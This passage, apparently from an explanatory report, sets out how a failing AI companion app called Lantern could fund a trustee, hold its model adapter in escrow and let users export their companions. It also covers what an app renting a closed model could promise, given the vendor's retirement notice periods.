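The trustee's money should be safe if lawyers have set up the trust so that Lantern no longer owns it. Running 22 groups of chips for 60 days would cost about $800,000, which leaves $200,000 for a few engineers. The trustee would need a contract with the chip supplier and working passwords beforehand, since Lantern's staff may leave within days. Character.AI's auction ended less than eight weeks after its filing, so 60 days might be long enough to find a buyer. If nobody buys Lantern, users have until 31 October to download their companions.

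After that, the escrow agent publishes the adapter and instructions, and anyone can combine them with the open-weight model. If that model is as large as the one in the example, Carla can't run it at home. Her best hope is that another small company hosts it for a few hundred subscribers and lets her load her export.

#### If the app rents its model

Lantern can promise all this because it has its own copy of the model. A company that rented a closed model from Anthropic could not preserve the weights or put them in escrow. It also could not wait for Anthropic's 60 days' notice to start a nine-month timetable, so it would have to count back nine months from the earliest retirement date. Anthropic says it will keep Claude Sonnet 5.5 until at least 28 September 2027, so an app on that model would have to warn its users by 28 December 2026. Since Anthropic usually sets the earliest retirement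 date a year after release, users would get the warning only about three months after the model's release.

The company could try to buy dedicated capacity for the months the guarantee didn't cover, or negotiate a longer guarantee before launch. If it could get neither, it should promise a shorter period of legacy access. It could still offer the export, the blind test and the trustee's money, because none of these requires owning the model.
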